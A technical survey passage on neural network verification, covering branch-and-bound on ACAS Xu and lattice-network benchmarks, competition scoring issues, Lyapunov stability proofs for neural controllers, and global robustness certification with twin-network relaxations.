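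Kaulen and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some instances never finished. Much of the delay was due to the method. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that Reluplex and Planet, another verifier from that year, are both forms of branch and bound that split neurons. As far as they could tell, neither had a rule for choosing which undecided piece to examine next. Bunel and colleagues changed the bounds, the kind of split and the rule for choosing splits, which made verification almost 100 times faster than with the earlier tools on their test cases. One of their changes was to split the input box. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, also split the five inputs of ACAS Xu into smaller intervals.

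In the 2025 competition, each of the 186 instances had a limit of 116 seconds. The organisers test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the others on one. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum decided every instance:

| Property | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2: in the box of property 1, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score | 45 | 6 | 39 |
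| 3 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4: like property 3, but the intruder is flying away at a lower speed | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

PyRAT decided 185 instances, CORA 183 and NNV 110. Five verifiers found a counterexample to property 7, which covers the whole operating range, each taking between 6 and 95 seconds.

Faster hardware explains part of the progress since 2017, but nnenum ran without a graphics processor and took less than 3.3 seconds on all but six instances. The networks and properties have not changed, so the 2017 verifier's loose bounds and splitting rule prevented the proofs, not the hardness of the problem.

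nnenum doesn't cut the input box into smaller boxes. It splits neurons, and records each split as a linear constraint on the inputs, so its pieces of the input region have slanted sides. On networks with 300 neurons, this works as well as cutting boxes.

The size of the region still affects how long some tools take. The box of property 1 has about 8,000 times the volume of the box of property 3. PyRAT took 10 to 76 seconds for each proof of property 1, but less than 9 seconds for all but one of its proofs of property 3. The difference was small for α,β-CROWN, which typically took about 8 seconds for property 1 and 7.5 for property 3, both including 6 seconds of start-up time.

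### Which input to cut

A verifier that splits inputs must choose which input to split at each step. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side of the box, which takes no computation but ignores the network. Suppose a ReLU receives v = 10x₁ + x₂, where x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Then v ranges from −12 to 12, and the triangle relaxation has a gap of up to 6. The rule picks x₂, which has the longest side, and halving it leaves two boxes in which the gap is still 5.5. Halving x₁ instead reduces the gap to 1.7 in both boxes.

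A better rule multiplies the width of each side by an estimate of how steeply the output depends on that input. Here that gives 20 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, so the verifier cuts x₁. ReluVal estimated the slopes from intervals that contain the network's gradient. PyRAT's ReCIPH heuristic ranks the inputs by coefficients that its bound computation already produces.

The verifier can also try every cut, compute quick bounds for both halves and keep the cut that improves the bounds most. Each split then takes 2n bound computations for n inputs, which is 10 for ACAS Xu but 6,144 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. This is one reason Bunel and colleagues split neurons instead when there are many inputs.

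Some tools also shrink a box before they split it. In the example of the maximum of two numbers, the triangle gave f(x, y) ≤ (x + y + 1)/2 on the unit square, and the claim was that f never exceeds 1.2. By this bound, a counterexample would need x + y > 1.4. Since neither input exceeds 1, both would have to be above 0.4, so the verifier can discard everything outside the square from 0.4 to 1. Computing the bound again on this smaller square leaves only the square from 0.8 to 1, where a third computation gives an upper limit of 1.1. This proves the claim without any splits, whereas input splitting alone needed three.

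Each round shortens the side of the square by twice the margin, so with a margin of 0.001, shrinking alone would take about 500 rounds, and splitting would be much faster. With no margin, the square doesn't shrink at all. Verifiers therefore combine shrinking with splitting. Clip-and-Verify added a shrinking step to α,β-CROWN in 2025, and CORA repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could still be unsafe.

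### Two inputs and millions of parameters

The ACAS Xu networks are small and also have few inputs, so results on them can't show which of the two makes the proofs possible. TLL Verify Bench separates these factors by varying network size while keeping two inputs and one output. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, built it from two-level lattice networks, which evaluate N linear functions, take the minimum within each of M groups of them, and return the maximum of these minimums. Every claim covers the whole square [−2, 2]² of inputs. The smallest networks have N = M = 8 and about 17,000 parameters, and the largest have N = M = 64 and 67 million.

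The 2025 competition used 32 instances. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA decided all of them, with 15 proofs and 17 refutations. Kaulen and colleagues give no size for the individual instances, but the running times rise in eight steps of four instances each, which matches the eight sizes. On that assumption, the results by size are:

| N = M | Proved | Refuted | CORA's longest proof (seconds) | PyRAT's longest proof (seconds) |
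|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 31 |
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 82 |
| 32 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 77 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 61 | 146 |
| 48 | 1 | 3 | 64 | 60 |
| 56 | 1 | 3 | 78 | 60 |
| 64 | 0 | 4 | none | none |

α,β-CROWN needed about 7 seconds for the proofs at the smallest size and 12 seconds for the one at N = 56. The number of parameters grows roughly with the fourth power of N, which puts the N = 56 network at about 40 million. A network can therefore grow more than 2,000-fold while the proof takes only a few seconds longer. No tool proved anything at 67 million parameters, because all four claims at that size were false.

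These networks are easier to verify than their parameter counts suggest. Ferlez rearranged their parallel branches into ordinary layers so that more tools could read them, which added many zeros to the weight matrices. Even the largest network combines only 64 linear functions. The thresholds are also random, chosen so that about half fall outside the network's range of outputs. Few of those are likely to fall just outside it, so most true claims hold by a comfortable margin.

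Network size did prevent two verifiers from proving most of the true claims. nnenum, which decided every ACAS Xu instance, proved only one of the 15 true claims, and NNV proved none, although both refuted all 17 false ones. Both tools track sets through the network layer by layer and split neurons when they need exact results. A large network has many more neurons to split, while its input square still has only two dimensions to split. That would explain the failures, although the competition did not test this.

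Image classifiers have the opposite combination. The networks in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark have 3,072 inputs but 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, far fewer than the largest lattice networks. α,β-CROWN decided 129 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each. The comparison is only suggestive, because these networks compute more complicated functions and the benchmark leaves out easy images.

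### Why the method stops at a handful of inputs

Dividing each of n inputs into k equal parts gives a grid of kⁿ boxes. With ten parts per input, the five inputs of ACAS Xu give 100,000 boxes, which a modern machine can check. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels would give 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Verifiers don't build such a grid. They split only the boxes they haven't yet decided, and they may cut one input many times and another never. This adaptive splitting explains why ACAS Xu takes seconds, but it isn't enough for the image. Suppose a verifier can process a million boxes and none of them passes early. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, each box can result from about 20 successive cuts. Twenty cuts can halve every side of a five-input box four times, but in a box with 784 inputs they can halve 20 sides once and leave the other 764 at full width.

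Each cut also tightens the bounds less when there are more inputs. If a neuron adds up n inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one input's range shortens the neuron's interval by a fraction of 1/(2n), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for 784. A good rule for choosing which input to cut hardly helps here, because every choice shortens the interval by the same small amount.

Adaptive splitting helps when large parts of the box pass at once, or when the output depends mainly on a few inputs. Its usefulness depends on how many inputs vary within the box, not how many the network takes. In the competition's VGGNet16 benchmark, an image has 150,528 input values, but some properties let only one pixel change, which leaves very few sides to cut. α,β-CROWN decided all 18 instances of that benchmark, whose network has 138 million parameters.

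### How to read the scores

The 116-second limit for each ACAS Xu instance comes from the competition's rules, not from any aviation requirement. The rules allow each benchmark six hours in total, which is 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances. An undecided instance therefore shows only that a tool could not finish in that time on the competition's hardware.

The organisers score each tool on a benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's points, so the best tool always gets 100, whatever share of the instances it decided. In the regular track, a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. When the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on CIFAR-100 although it left 71 of the 200 instances undecided.

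Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers accept a claim of proof unless another tool refutes it. One tool, SobolBox, samples points, searches for the extreme outputs near them and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got full marks on TLL Verify Bench, including credit for 15 proofs, although it had not proved any of those properties.

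On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, SobolBox marked 816 of 1,080 properties as holding. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647, so at most 433 can hold. Under the organisers' strict rule, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property when they run it on their own machine. Rounding can make a counterexample fail there even if it worked on the machine that found it. The organisers penalised 21 of SobolBox's results under this rule and 403 with a tolerance of one millionth.

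The same change moved NNV from first place to last on CIFAR-100. Under the strict rule, NNV got credit for 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN had 100. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs turned out to be wrong. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and these answers probably came from it.

The ACAS Xu results are much more reliable. Every refutation has a counterexample, the counts are identical under both rules, and three verifiers that use different methods agree on all 186 instances.

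Filtering distorts the percentages further. Some benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, leave out the instances that plain CROWN can prove. For example, if CROWN could prove 200 of 400 images and α,β-CROWN decided 129 of the other 200, α,β-CROWN would score 64.5% on the filtered benchmark but 82% on all 400 images. A low score on a filtered benchmark therefore understates what a verifier can do on ordinary images. ACAS Xu and TLL Verify Bench are not filtered this way.

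Tool developers also influence what the competition measures, because they vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of them choose it. They can tune their tools to the benchmarks as well. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) left 53 days between the deadline for new benchmarks and the deadline for final tool scripts, and the ACAS Xu instances have been public for years. A perfect score on ACAS Xu shows that these properties are provable, but not that a verifier would do as well on a new network with five inputs. It also no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another, and researchers have started to rewrite the ACAS Xu networks to make the same properties harder to prove.

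## Stability of a neural controller over a region of states

An ACAS Xu property concerns a single piece of advice. A network that balances a pole or flies a drone, by contrast, acts many times a second, and each action changes the state that determines the next one. Engineers want such a controller to bring the system to a target state, such as a drone hovering level, from every starting state in some region. A verifier could compute bounds through hundreds of steps, but the bounds would grow looser with each step.

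Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, published in 1892, can prove stability by examining only one step from each state in the region. It uses a function V that behaves like energy, zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every such step lowers V by enough, the system must approach the target.

Let x be the state, u(x) the controller's action and x⁺ = f(x, u(x)) the state one step later, where f describes the physics. The condition is

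V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. With κ = 0.1 it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps.

This works only if the later states satisfy the condition too. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers the states in a box B for which V(x) is below a threshold ρ, and also requires x⁺ to stay in B. Since V falls, V(x⁺) is also below ρ, so the same argument applies to x⁺.

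Training usually produces the Lyapunov function V together with the controller, so a counterexample to the Lyapunov condition shows only that this V fails as a proof of stability. The controller may still be stable, and another V might prove it. A counterexample to an ACAS Xu property, by contrast, shows that the network gives bad advice.

### The control loop as one query

A counterexample is a state x in B with V(x) < ρ from which V does not decrease enough or the next state, x⁺, leaves B. To rule out counterexamples, a verifier has to bound a chain of functions in which the controller maps x to an action, the dynamics map x and the action to x⁺, and V is applied to x⁺. The decrease in V also depends on V(x).

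Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, merge the chain into a single output,

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x)},

where e(x) adds up the distances by which x⁺ exceeds the limits of B. The first term is positive only below the threshold, and the second only if the step breaks a requirement. So g is positive exactly at the counterexamples, and the query asks for an x in B with g(x) > 0. Even version 1.0 of VNN-LIB can express that, provided someone has packed the controller, the dynamics and both copies of V into one network file.

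The stability condition is harder to bound than a ReLU network of the same size because it includes the system's dynamics. A pendulum's acceleration contains the sine of its angle, and a drone's contains products of sines and thrusts. Solvers that assign each ReLU a binary variable need a piecewise linear approximation of these functions. Yang and colleagues instead extended α,β-CROWN to handle trigonometric functions directly and had it split the input box into smaller boxes.

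The networks are tiny, so their number of neurons doesn't explain why these proofs are slow. The controllers in both papers' experiments have eight neurons in each hidden layer, and for the larger systems V is a quadratic function with trained coefficients instead of a network.

### Why the target is the hardest state

V is zero at the target, and because the system stays there, V is also zero after the step. The condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true with no margin.

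A one-input version of a small example from Yang and colleagues shows how the margin in the condition shrinks near the origin. The system is x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller is u = −x, and V(x) = x². Then x⁺ = 0.9x, and with κ = 0.1 the condition is 0.81x² ≤ 0.9x². The margin is 0.09x², which is 0.09 at x = 1 but only 0.000009 at x = 0.01.

A linear relaxation bounds a squared term from above by the line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent. On a box from 0 to b, the upper line for V(x⁺) is 0.81bx, and the tangent to V(x) at a point m is 2mx − m². The best choice of m is 0.45b, which gives an upper limit of about 0.18b² on V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x), whose true maximum is 0. Halving b divides the limit by four, but it stays positive for every b, so the box that touches the target never passes.

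Away from the target, the same calculation proves the condition on any box from a to b if b is at most 1.92a. Eight boxes are enough to cover everything from 0.01 to 1, and each further factor of ten toward the target takes about 3.5 more. A verifier can therefore get arbitrarily close to the target with few boxes, but no finite number of them reaches it. Requiring faster convergence reduces the margin everywhere. With κ = 0.18, b can be at most 1.25a, and covering 0.01 to 1 takes 21 boxes.

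The outcome is different for V(x) = |x|. Suppose κ = 0.05, so that 0.9|x| must not exceed 0.95|x|. The proof succeeds on a box from 0 to b, even though the margin at the target is zero, because both sides are linear there and the relaxation is exact. It fails on a box from −b to b because the verifier relaxes the two absolute values separately, so the box has to be cut exactly at the target. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's splitting rule to favour cuts there, which suits the version of their V that contains absolute values. This doesn't always help with several inputs, because a term such as |x₁ − x₂| bends along a diagonal through the target, and no cut parallel to the sides of the box follows it.

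Some requirements at the target need no proof, because the networks' design guarantees them. Yang and colleagues subtract the controller network's output at the target and add the action that holds the system there, so the target is always a resting state. They build V similarly, so it is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) define V as a network followed by a sigmoid. Nothing forces this V to be exactly zero at the target, so violations nearby are unavoidable. The researchers therefore verify only the states where V is between a small value c₁ and a larger value c₂. The proof shows that the system reaches the small region around the target, not that it converges to the target itself. Li and colleagues argue that this suffices for most practical needs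 if the region is small enough. It would probably suffice for a drone that has to hover within a millimetre of a point.

Shi and colleagues state the condition for every state in the box, including the target. For the quadratic V they use on larger systems, separate linear bounds can't prove the condition, for the reason shown in the example. Their verification runs presumably excluded a tiny neighbourhood of the target or allowed a numerical tolerance, although the paper describes neither.

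### How large a region

Before Yang and colleagues, researchers usually proved that V falls everywhere in the box and then looked for the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. This condition is stricter than necessary, because V need not fall outside that set, and the resulting set can leave out stable states. In the example with two inputs, the system is stable on the whole box, a square with sides of length 2, but the largest such set is a disc that covers 79% of it. Yang and colleagues require V to fall only where V(x) < ρ, and allow this set to extend past the sides of the box as long as the next state stays inside the box. This lets them prove stability on the whole square.

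The difference grows with the number of inputs. A ball that just fits into a cube fills 8% of it in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

They searched for counterexamples by following gradients, trained the controller and V on them, and ran the verifier at the end. This training makes the condition true at more points but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. Shi and colleagues report that verification took 25 to 39 seconds for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, which have two inputs each, and 1.1 hours for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, which has six inputs.

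The hardest case was a drone whose controller receives only readings from four lidar beams. A second network estimates the state from these readings, and the proof must also cover its possible errors, which brings the number of inputs to eight. Verification took 8.9 hours. The region had a volume of 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, the same as an eight-dimensional cube with sides of about 0.1.

### Training with branch and bound

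Shi and colleagues changed the training to make the proof easier. Their method, CT-BaB, minimises the verifier's upper bound on g over whole boxes instead of the violations at single points. Gradient descent can reduce this bound because bound propagation is differentiable. Earlier training methods of this kind dealt with small neighbourhoods of individual images, but a single bound over the whole of B would be far too loose to be useful.

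CT-BaB therefore first cuts B into a grid of roughly 10,000 to 60,000 boxes. After each training epoch, it halves every box that still fails the check, splitting along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss. For the six-input drone, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

Low limits on g are not enough, because training could satisfy the condition by making V large everywhere, leaving almost no states below the threshold. The loss therefore includes an extra term that adds a penalty when too few random states lie in the region.

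At the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes passed in every system, and α,β-CROWN split the rest further until they all passed. α,β-CROWN can start either from B or from the boxes that training produced, and the table gives the time for each. The share of B is the volume of the proved region divided by the volume of B. Shi and colleagues estimated the proved region's volume on a grid of points.

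| System | Inputs | Share of B | Subproblems | Time from training boxes | Time from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 s | 12.4 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 79% | 14,196 | 2.2 s | 12.0 s |
| Path following, wide steering range | 2 | 58% | 60,079 | 3.0 s | 19.2 s |
| Path following, narrow steering range | 2 | 39% | 78,144 | 3.6 s | 17.2 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 52% | 134,187 | 5.3 s | 48.8 s |
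| Pole on a cart | 4 | 8% | 17,940 | 2.7 s | 68 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 0.9% | 41 million | 16 s | 109 s |
| Drone | 6 | 1.0% | 154 million | 49 s | 144 s |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h | more than 12 h |

(The subproblem counts seem to belong to the runs that started from the training boxes, since 12 subproblems could hardly cover the first pendulum's box.)

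The small shares at the bottom look worse than they are. With a quadratic V, the region is an ellipsoid, except where the box cuts it off, and an ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box can fill only a limited share of the box.

Shi and colleagues emphasise the lidar drone, where verification was 11 times faster than for Yang and colleagues' controller and the region had 164 times the volume. In eight dimensions, that is 1.9 times the width in each direction. The speed also depends on loading the training boxes. When α,β-CROWN started from B, it had not finished after 12 hours, although the region it was trying to verify was larger than the earlier controller's.

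Those boxes are part of the proof, so the comparison should include the time spent on them. CT-BaB took two hours to train the lidar drone's controller, against 7.5 minutes for the earlier method, but training and verification together took 2.8 hours instead of 9.0. For the six-input drone, the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, but the region was 16 times larger, or 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

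The six-input drone is also the best evidence that the training makes networks easier to verify. Even without the training boxes, α,β-CROWN took 144 seconds, against 1.1 hours for the earlier controller, and proved a larger region. (What such training does to the comparison between networks in general is a matter for a later section.)

In the lidar drone's run, about 1.2 million boxes failed to pass at the end of training, and settling them took 2.7 billion subproblems, or more than 2,000 each. As with ACAS Xu, each extra input multiplies the number of boxes needed for a region. Shi and colleagues have tested only systems with few inputs, and they warn that verification may fail altogether when there are too many. They suggest also splitting neurons during training, but leave this to future work.

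### Discarding parts of boxes

A counterexample to the Lyapunov condition must have V(x) < ρ, and Clip-and-Verify, the step in α,β-CROWN that shrinks input boxes, can use this as an extra constraint. Suppose V(x) = x², ρ = 1, and the box runs from 0 to 2. The tangent at x = 1 gives V(x) ≥ 2x − 1, which is at least 1 when x ≥ 1. The verifier can therefore drop the right half of the box without analyzing the controller.

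With several inputs, the constraint cuts the box at a slant. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to use this cut. Relaxed clipping replaces the remaining piece with the smallest box around it, which brings back some of the states the constraint had excluded. Complete clipping keeps the slanted cut and uses it to tighten the bounds on individual neurons.

In a worked example, x₁ lies between −1 and 2, x₂ lies between −2 and 1, and the constraint is x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. One neuron receives 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, which can be as large as 5 on the original box. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which lowers the neuron's upper bound to about −2.7. Complete clipping gives −3, the exact maximum. Both methods make the neuron stable, but the difference between their bounds accumulates in deeper networks.

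Complete clipping solves a small linear program for each neuron. With one constraint, Zhou and colleagues reduce this to finding the best value of a single multiplier, which they do exactly by sorting as many candidates as there are inputs. With several constraints, they adjust one multiplier at a time. In a test on ACAS Xu, their method was about 880 times faster than a standard solver that stopped after ten iterations, and about as accurate.

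They measured the effect on lsnc, a set of Lyapunov properties from the 2024 competition, and on harder problems with a limit of three days each:

| Test | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc, 40 properties | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Drone | not finished after 72 h | 2.6 billion, 58 h | 1.1 billion, 22 h |
| Drone, larger region | not finished after 72 h | not finished after 72 h | 1.5 billion, 29 h |

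The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions. On the lsnc benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. It also proved nothing new, since α,β-CROWN decided all 40 properties without clipping, in about three seconds each.

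Clipping also reduced the verification time on the two drone problems. The verifier could not finish either problem in 72 hours without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished the first in less than a third of that time and the second in about 40% of it. Clipping adds work on each box, but it saves time overall when the search is long enough.

Few other verifiers can attempt these properties. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, PyRAT proved 15 of the 40 lsnc properties, and nnenum, Marabou, NNV, CORA and NeuralSAT did not support the benchmark. The 2025 competition had two benchmarks on neural controllers, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve. CORA and nnenum, which had done well on ACAS Xu, did not enter either one.

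The long drone runs proved less than their setting suggests. They concern controllers like those Li and colleagues train, which operate in continuous time instead of discrete steps. For these controllers, the Lyapunov function V must decrease along the direction of motion, so the query contains the gradient of V multiplied by the dynamics instead of a second copy of V. Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound such products. They report regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those from earlier methods, and proofs 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an older solver for nonlinear formulas. Like Yang and colleagues, they train on counterexamples and not on the verifier's bounds.

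The box in the first drone problem is 4 to 30 times as wide in each input as the one CT-BaB used, but Zhou and colleagues checked only the states in it where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. For the larger region, they checked only those where V lies between 2.0 and 2.1. In continuous time a trajectory can't jump over such a band, so a proof that V falls throughout the band shows that no trajectory starting in the region it encloses can cross it. This is a useful safety guarantee, but it doesn't show that the drone ever reaches the target. To show that, the proof would also have to establish that V falls throughout the enclosed region, except in whatever small neighbourhood of the target it leaves out.

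## Global robustness: comparing two runs of the same network

Global robustness compares a network's outputs at any two inputs in the domain that are close to each other. For instance, a cruise control network should not brake hard for one camera image and accelerate for another that looks almost the same. The Lyapunov condition also makes a comparison, of V at two states, but there the earlier state determines the later one.

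Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs, the reference image, so the verifier only has to search a small box around it. But the proof covers no other reference image, and nobody can list in advance every image a car's camera will record.

A network is (ε, δ)-globally robust on a domain Ω if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in Ω that differ by at most ε in every input,

where f is one of the network's outputs. For a classifier, this limits how far a score can move, not which class wins. But if no score can change by more than δ, an input whose highest score leads by more than 2δ keeps its class, because the leader loses at most δ and a rival gains at most δ.

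### Two copies of one ReLU

Katz and colleagues proposed a way to check this property in 2017, together with Reluplex. The verifier runs two copies of the network with the same weights but separate inputs x and x′. A counterexample is a pair of inputs in Ω that differ by at most ε in every coordinate and for which f(x) − f(x′) > δ. The query needs no absolute value, because swapping the inputs reverses the sign of the difference. In VNN-LIB 1.0, users have to merge the copies into one network file, but version 2.0 allows several networks in a query.

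The two copies together have twice as many inputs and ReLUs as the original network. For an ACAS Xu network, halving every side of the input box once gives 1,024 boxes instead of 32. If the original network has k unstable neurons, neuron splitting can produce 4ᵏ cases instead of 2ᵏ.

The bounds also become much looser. Suppose a ReLU receives x in one copy and x′ in the other, both between −1 and 1 and at most 0.01 apart. The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input, so the two outputs differ by at most 0.01. A verifier that relaxes the copies separately uses the upper side of the triangle for x and the two lower sides for x′:

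ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x′).

The right-hand side is largest at x′ = 0 and x = 0.01, where it equals (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505. This is about 50 times the true limit.

Reducing ε hardly helps. If x and x′ lie between −r and r, the limit is (r + ε)/2, so even two identical inputs get a limit of r/2. The error depends on the width of the domain, which is large by definition for a global property. To bring the limit down to 0.02, the verifier would have to cut the interval around zero to r = 0.03. With five inputs, and ε equal to a hundredth of each input's range, a full grid of boxes of width ε would contain ten billion boxes.

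Splitting the ReLU in the first copy works here. If x ≥ 0, the ReLU returns x, and since ReLU(x′) is at least x′, the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) is at most x − x′, which is at most 0.01. If x < 0, the ReLU returns 0 and the difference can't be positive. But verifying a real network requires such splits for many neurons at once.

### Bounding the difference directly

A better method treats the difference between the copies as a quantity of its own. Let Δ = x − x′ be the difference before the ReLU and D the difference after it. A ReLU never falls, and it never rises faster than its input, so D always lies between 0 and Δ. If we plot D against Δ, the possible points fill two triangles that touch at the origin. The smallest convex region that contains both is a parallelogram, whose slanted sides give

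(Δ − ε)/2 ≤ D ≤ (Δ + ε)/2.

For ε = 0.01, this limits D to 0.01, the exact value, without a split. The interval from −1 to 1 no longer appears in the calculation. The relaxation still has a gap. At Δ = 0 it allows D to be as large as 0.005, although D is actually 0 because equal inputs give equal outputs. This gap shrinks with ε.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) extends these bounds to whole networks. Its method, ITNE, adds two variables for every neuron, the difference between the copies before the ReLU and the difference after it. At the inputs, each difference lies between −ε and ε. A linear layer multiplies the differences by its weights, and its biases cancel. At each ReLU, ITNE uses the parallelogram to bound the difference and the ordinary triangle to bound one of the copies.

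They illustrate the effect on a network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂),
h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂),
y = max(0, h₁ − h₂).

If each input changes by at most 0.1, y changes by at most 0.2. ITNE's linear relaxation gives a limit of 0.275. With separately relaxed copies, each output lies between 0 and 1.44, so the limit on the difference is 1.44, about seven times the true value. (The paper lists a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for the difference and calls it 10.9 times too wide, but its own limits on the two outputs rule out differences that large.)

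ITNE also divides the network into blocks of a few layers, and it models some ReLUs exactly with yes-or-no variables. Wang, Huang and Zhu compared it with Reluplex and with an exact mixed-integer solver on small networks that predict a car's fuel consumption:

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer solver | ITNE | ITNE's limit compared with the exact one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 13% higher |
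| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 37% higher |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 32% higher |
| 32 | more than 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 40% higher |
| 64 | more than 24 h | more than 24 h | 50 s | unknown |

ITNE also produced limits for digit classifiers with up to 5,824 hidden neurons in less than five hours each. For one output of the largest network, the limit was 1.521, while attacks on images from the dataset changed the output by up to 0.519. These results prove the property for δ of at least 1.521 and refute it for δ below 0.519, but leave it undecided for values in between.

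Whether such a limit is tight enough depends on what the engineer needs. In a simulated cruise control system, a network estimated the distance to the car ahead from a camera image. The controller keeps the car safe if the estimate is wrong by at most 0.14. ITNE proved that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. Adding 0.0730 for the network's ordinary error gives 0.1298, slightly below 0.14. But the 0.0730 is the worst error found in a dataset, so the safety claim depends partly on measurement.

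### Splitting on the sign of the difference

RaVeN, which Banerjee, Xu and Singh published in 2024, uses the same parallelogram and adds information about the individual copies. For example, if a neuron is off in both copies, the difference after the ReLU is zero whatever it was before. RaVeN doesn't split, so it can't tighten a limit that is too loose.

RABBit, from the same year, does use branch and bound on several runs of a network, splitting neurons in the individual copies. However, the property it deals with concerns a single change that fools the network on many images at once.

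*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on the differences instead. Its verifier, SABRE, takes a neuron and considers Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0 separately. Each case keeps one of the two triangles in the plot of D against Δ, so the verifier no longer needs the larger parallelogram. At the first split, swapping x and x′ turns one case into the other, so a proof of one also covers the other.

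This kind of splitting can't settle every query, so SABRE isn't a complete verifier. Even when the sign of every difference is known, D can lie anywhere between 0 and Δ, depending on whether the ReLU is on in each copy. This leaves a gap in the relaxation. Splitting the individual neurons in both copies would eventually make everything linear, but it may take far too many splits.

SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each split would improve the limit on the output. It gets this estimate from the dual of the linear program, a second optimisation problem whose value is also a valid limit. That value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can quickly calculate how one neuron's terms would change after a split. Bunel and colleagues' rule for ordinary neuron splitting works the same way.

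Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 instances. They ran RaVeN on each one, then applied branch and bound to those it left undecided. For comparison, they also split single neurons, using two selection rules. The table shows the better rule's result for each benchmark. The last column combines RaVeN and SABRE.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Instances | Time limit | RaVeN | Added by splitting single neurons | Added by SABRE | Share solved |
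|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 12 | 67 | 47% |
| Digits, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 27 | 54 | 54% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 8 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photos) | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 min | 10 | 31 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 min | 9 | 24 | 33 | 36% |
| All | | 817 | | 115 | 102 | 204 | 39% |

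On ACAS Xu, RaVeN proved 42 of the 230 properties and SABRE added 67. Over all five benchmarks, they proved 319 of 817. (The paper counts "solved" instances. SABRE can also return a counterexample, but the researchers describe the solved instances as verified, so these are presumably all proofs.)

Nobody knows whether the other 498 properties hold, so 39% is not the share of true properties that the tools can prove. The paper's description of the instances gives the values of ε but not δ, so the size of the margins is also unknown. On ACAS Xu, ε was 0.1, and the networks receive scaled inputs that each span a range of about 1. If ε applies to the scaled inputs, two situations count as close even when the intruder's distance differs by about 6,000 feet. A good collision avoidance network might have to change its scores considerably over that distance.

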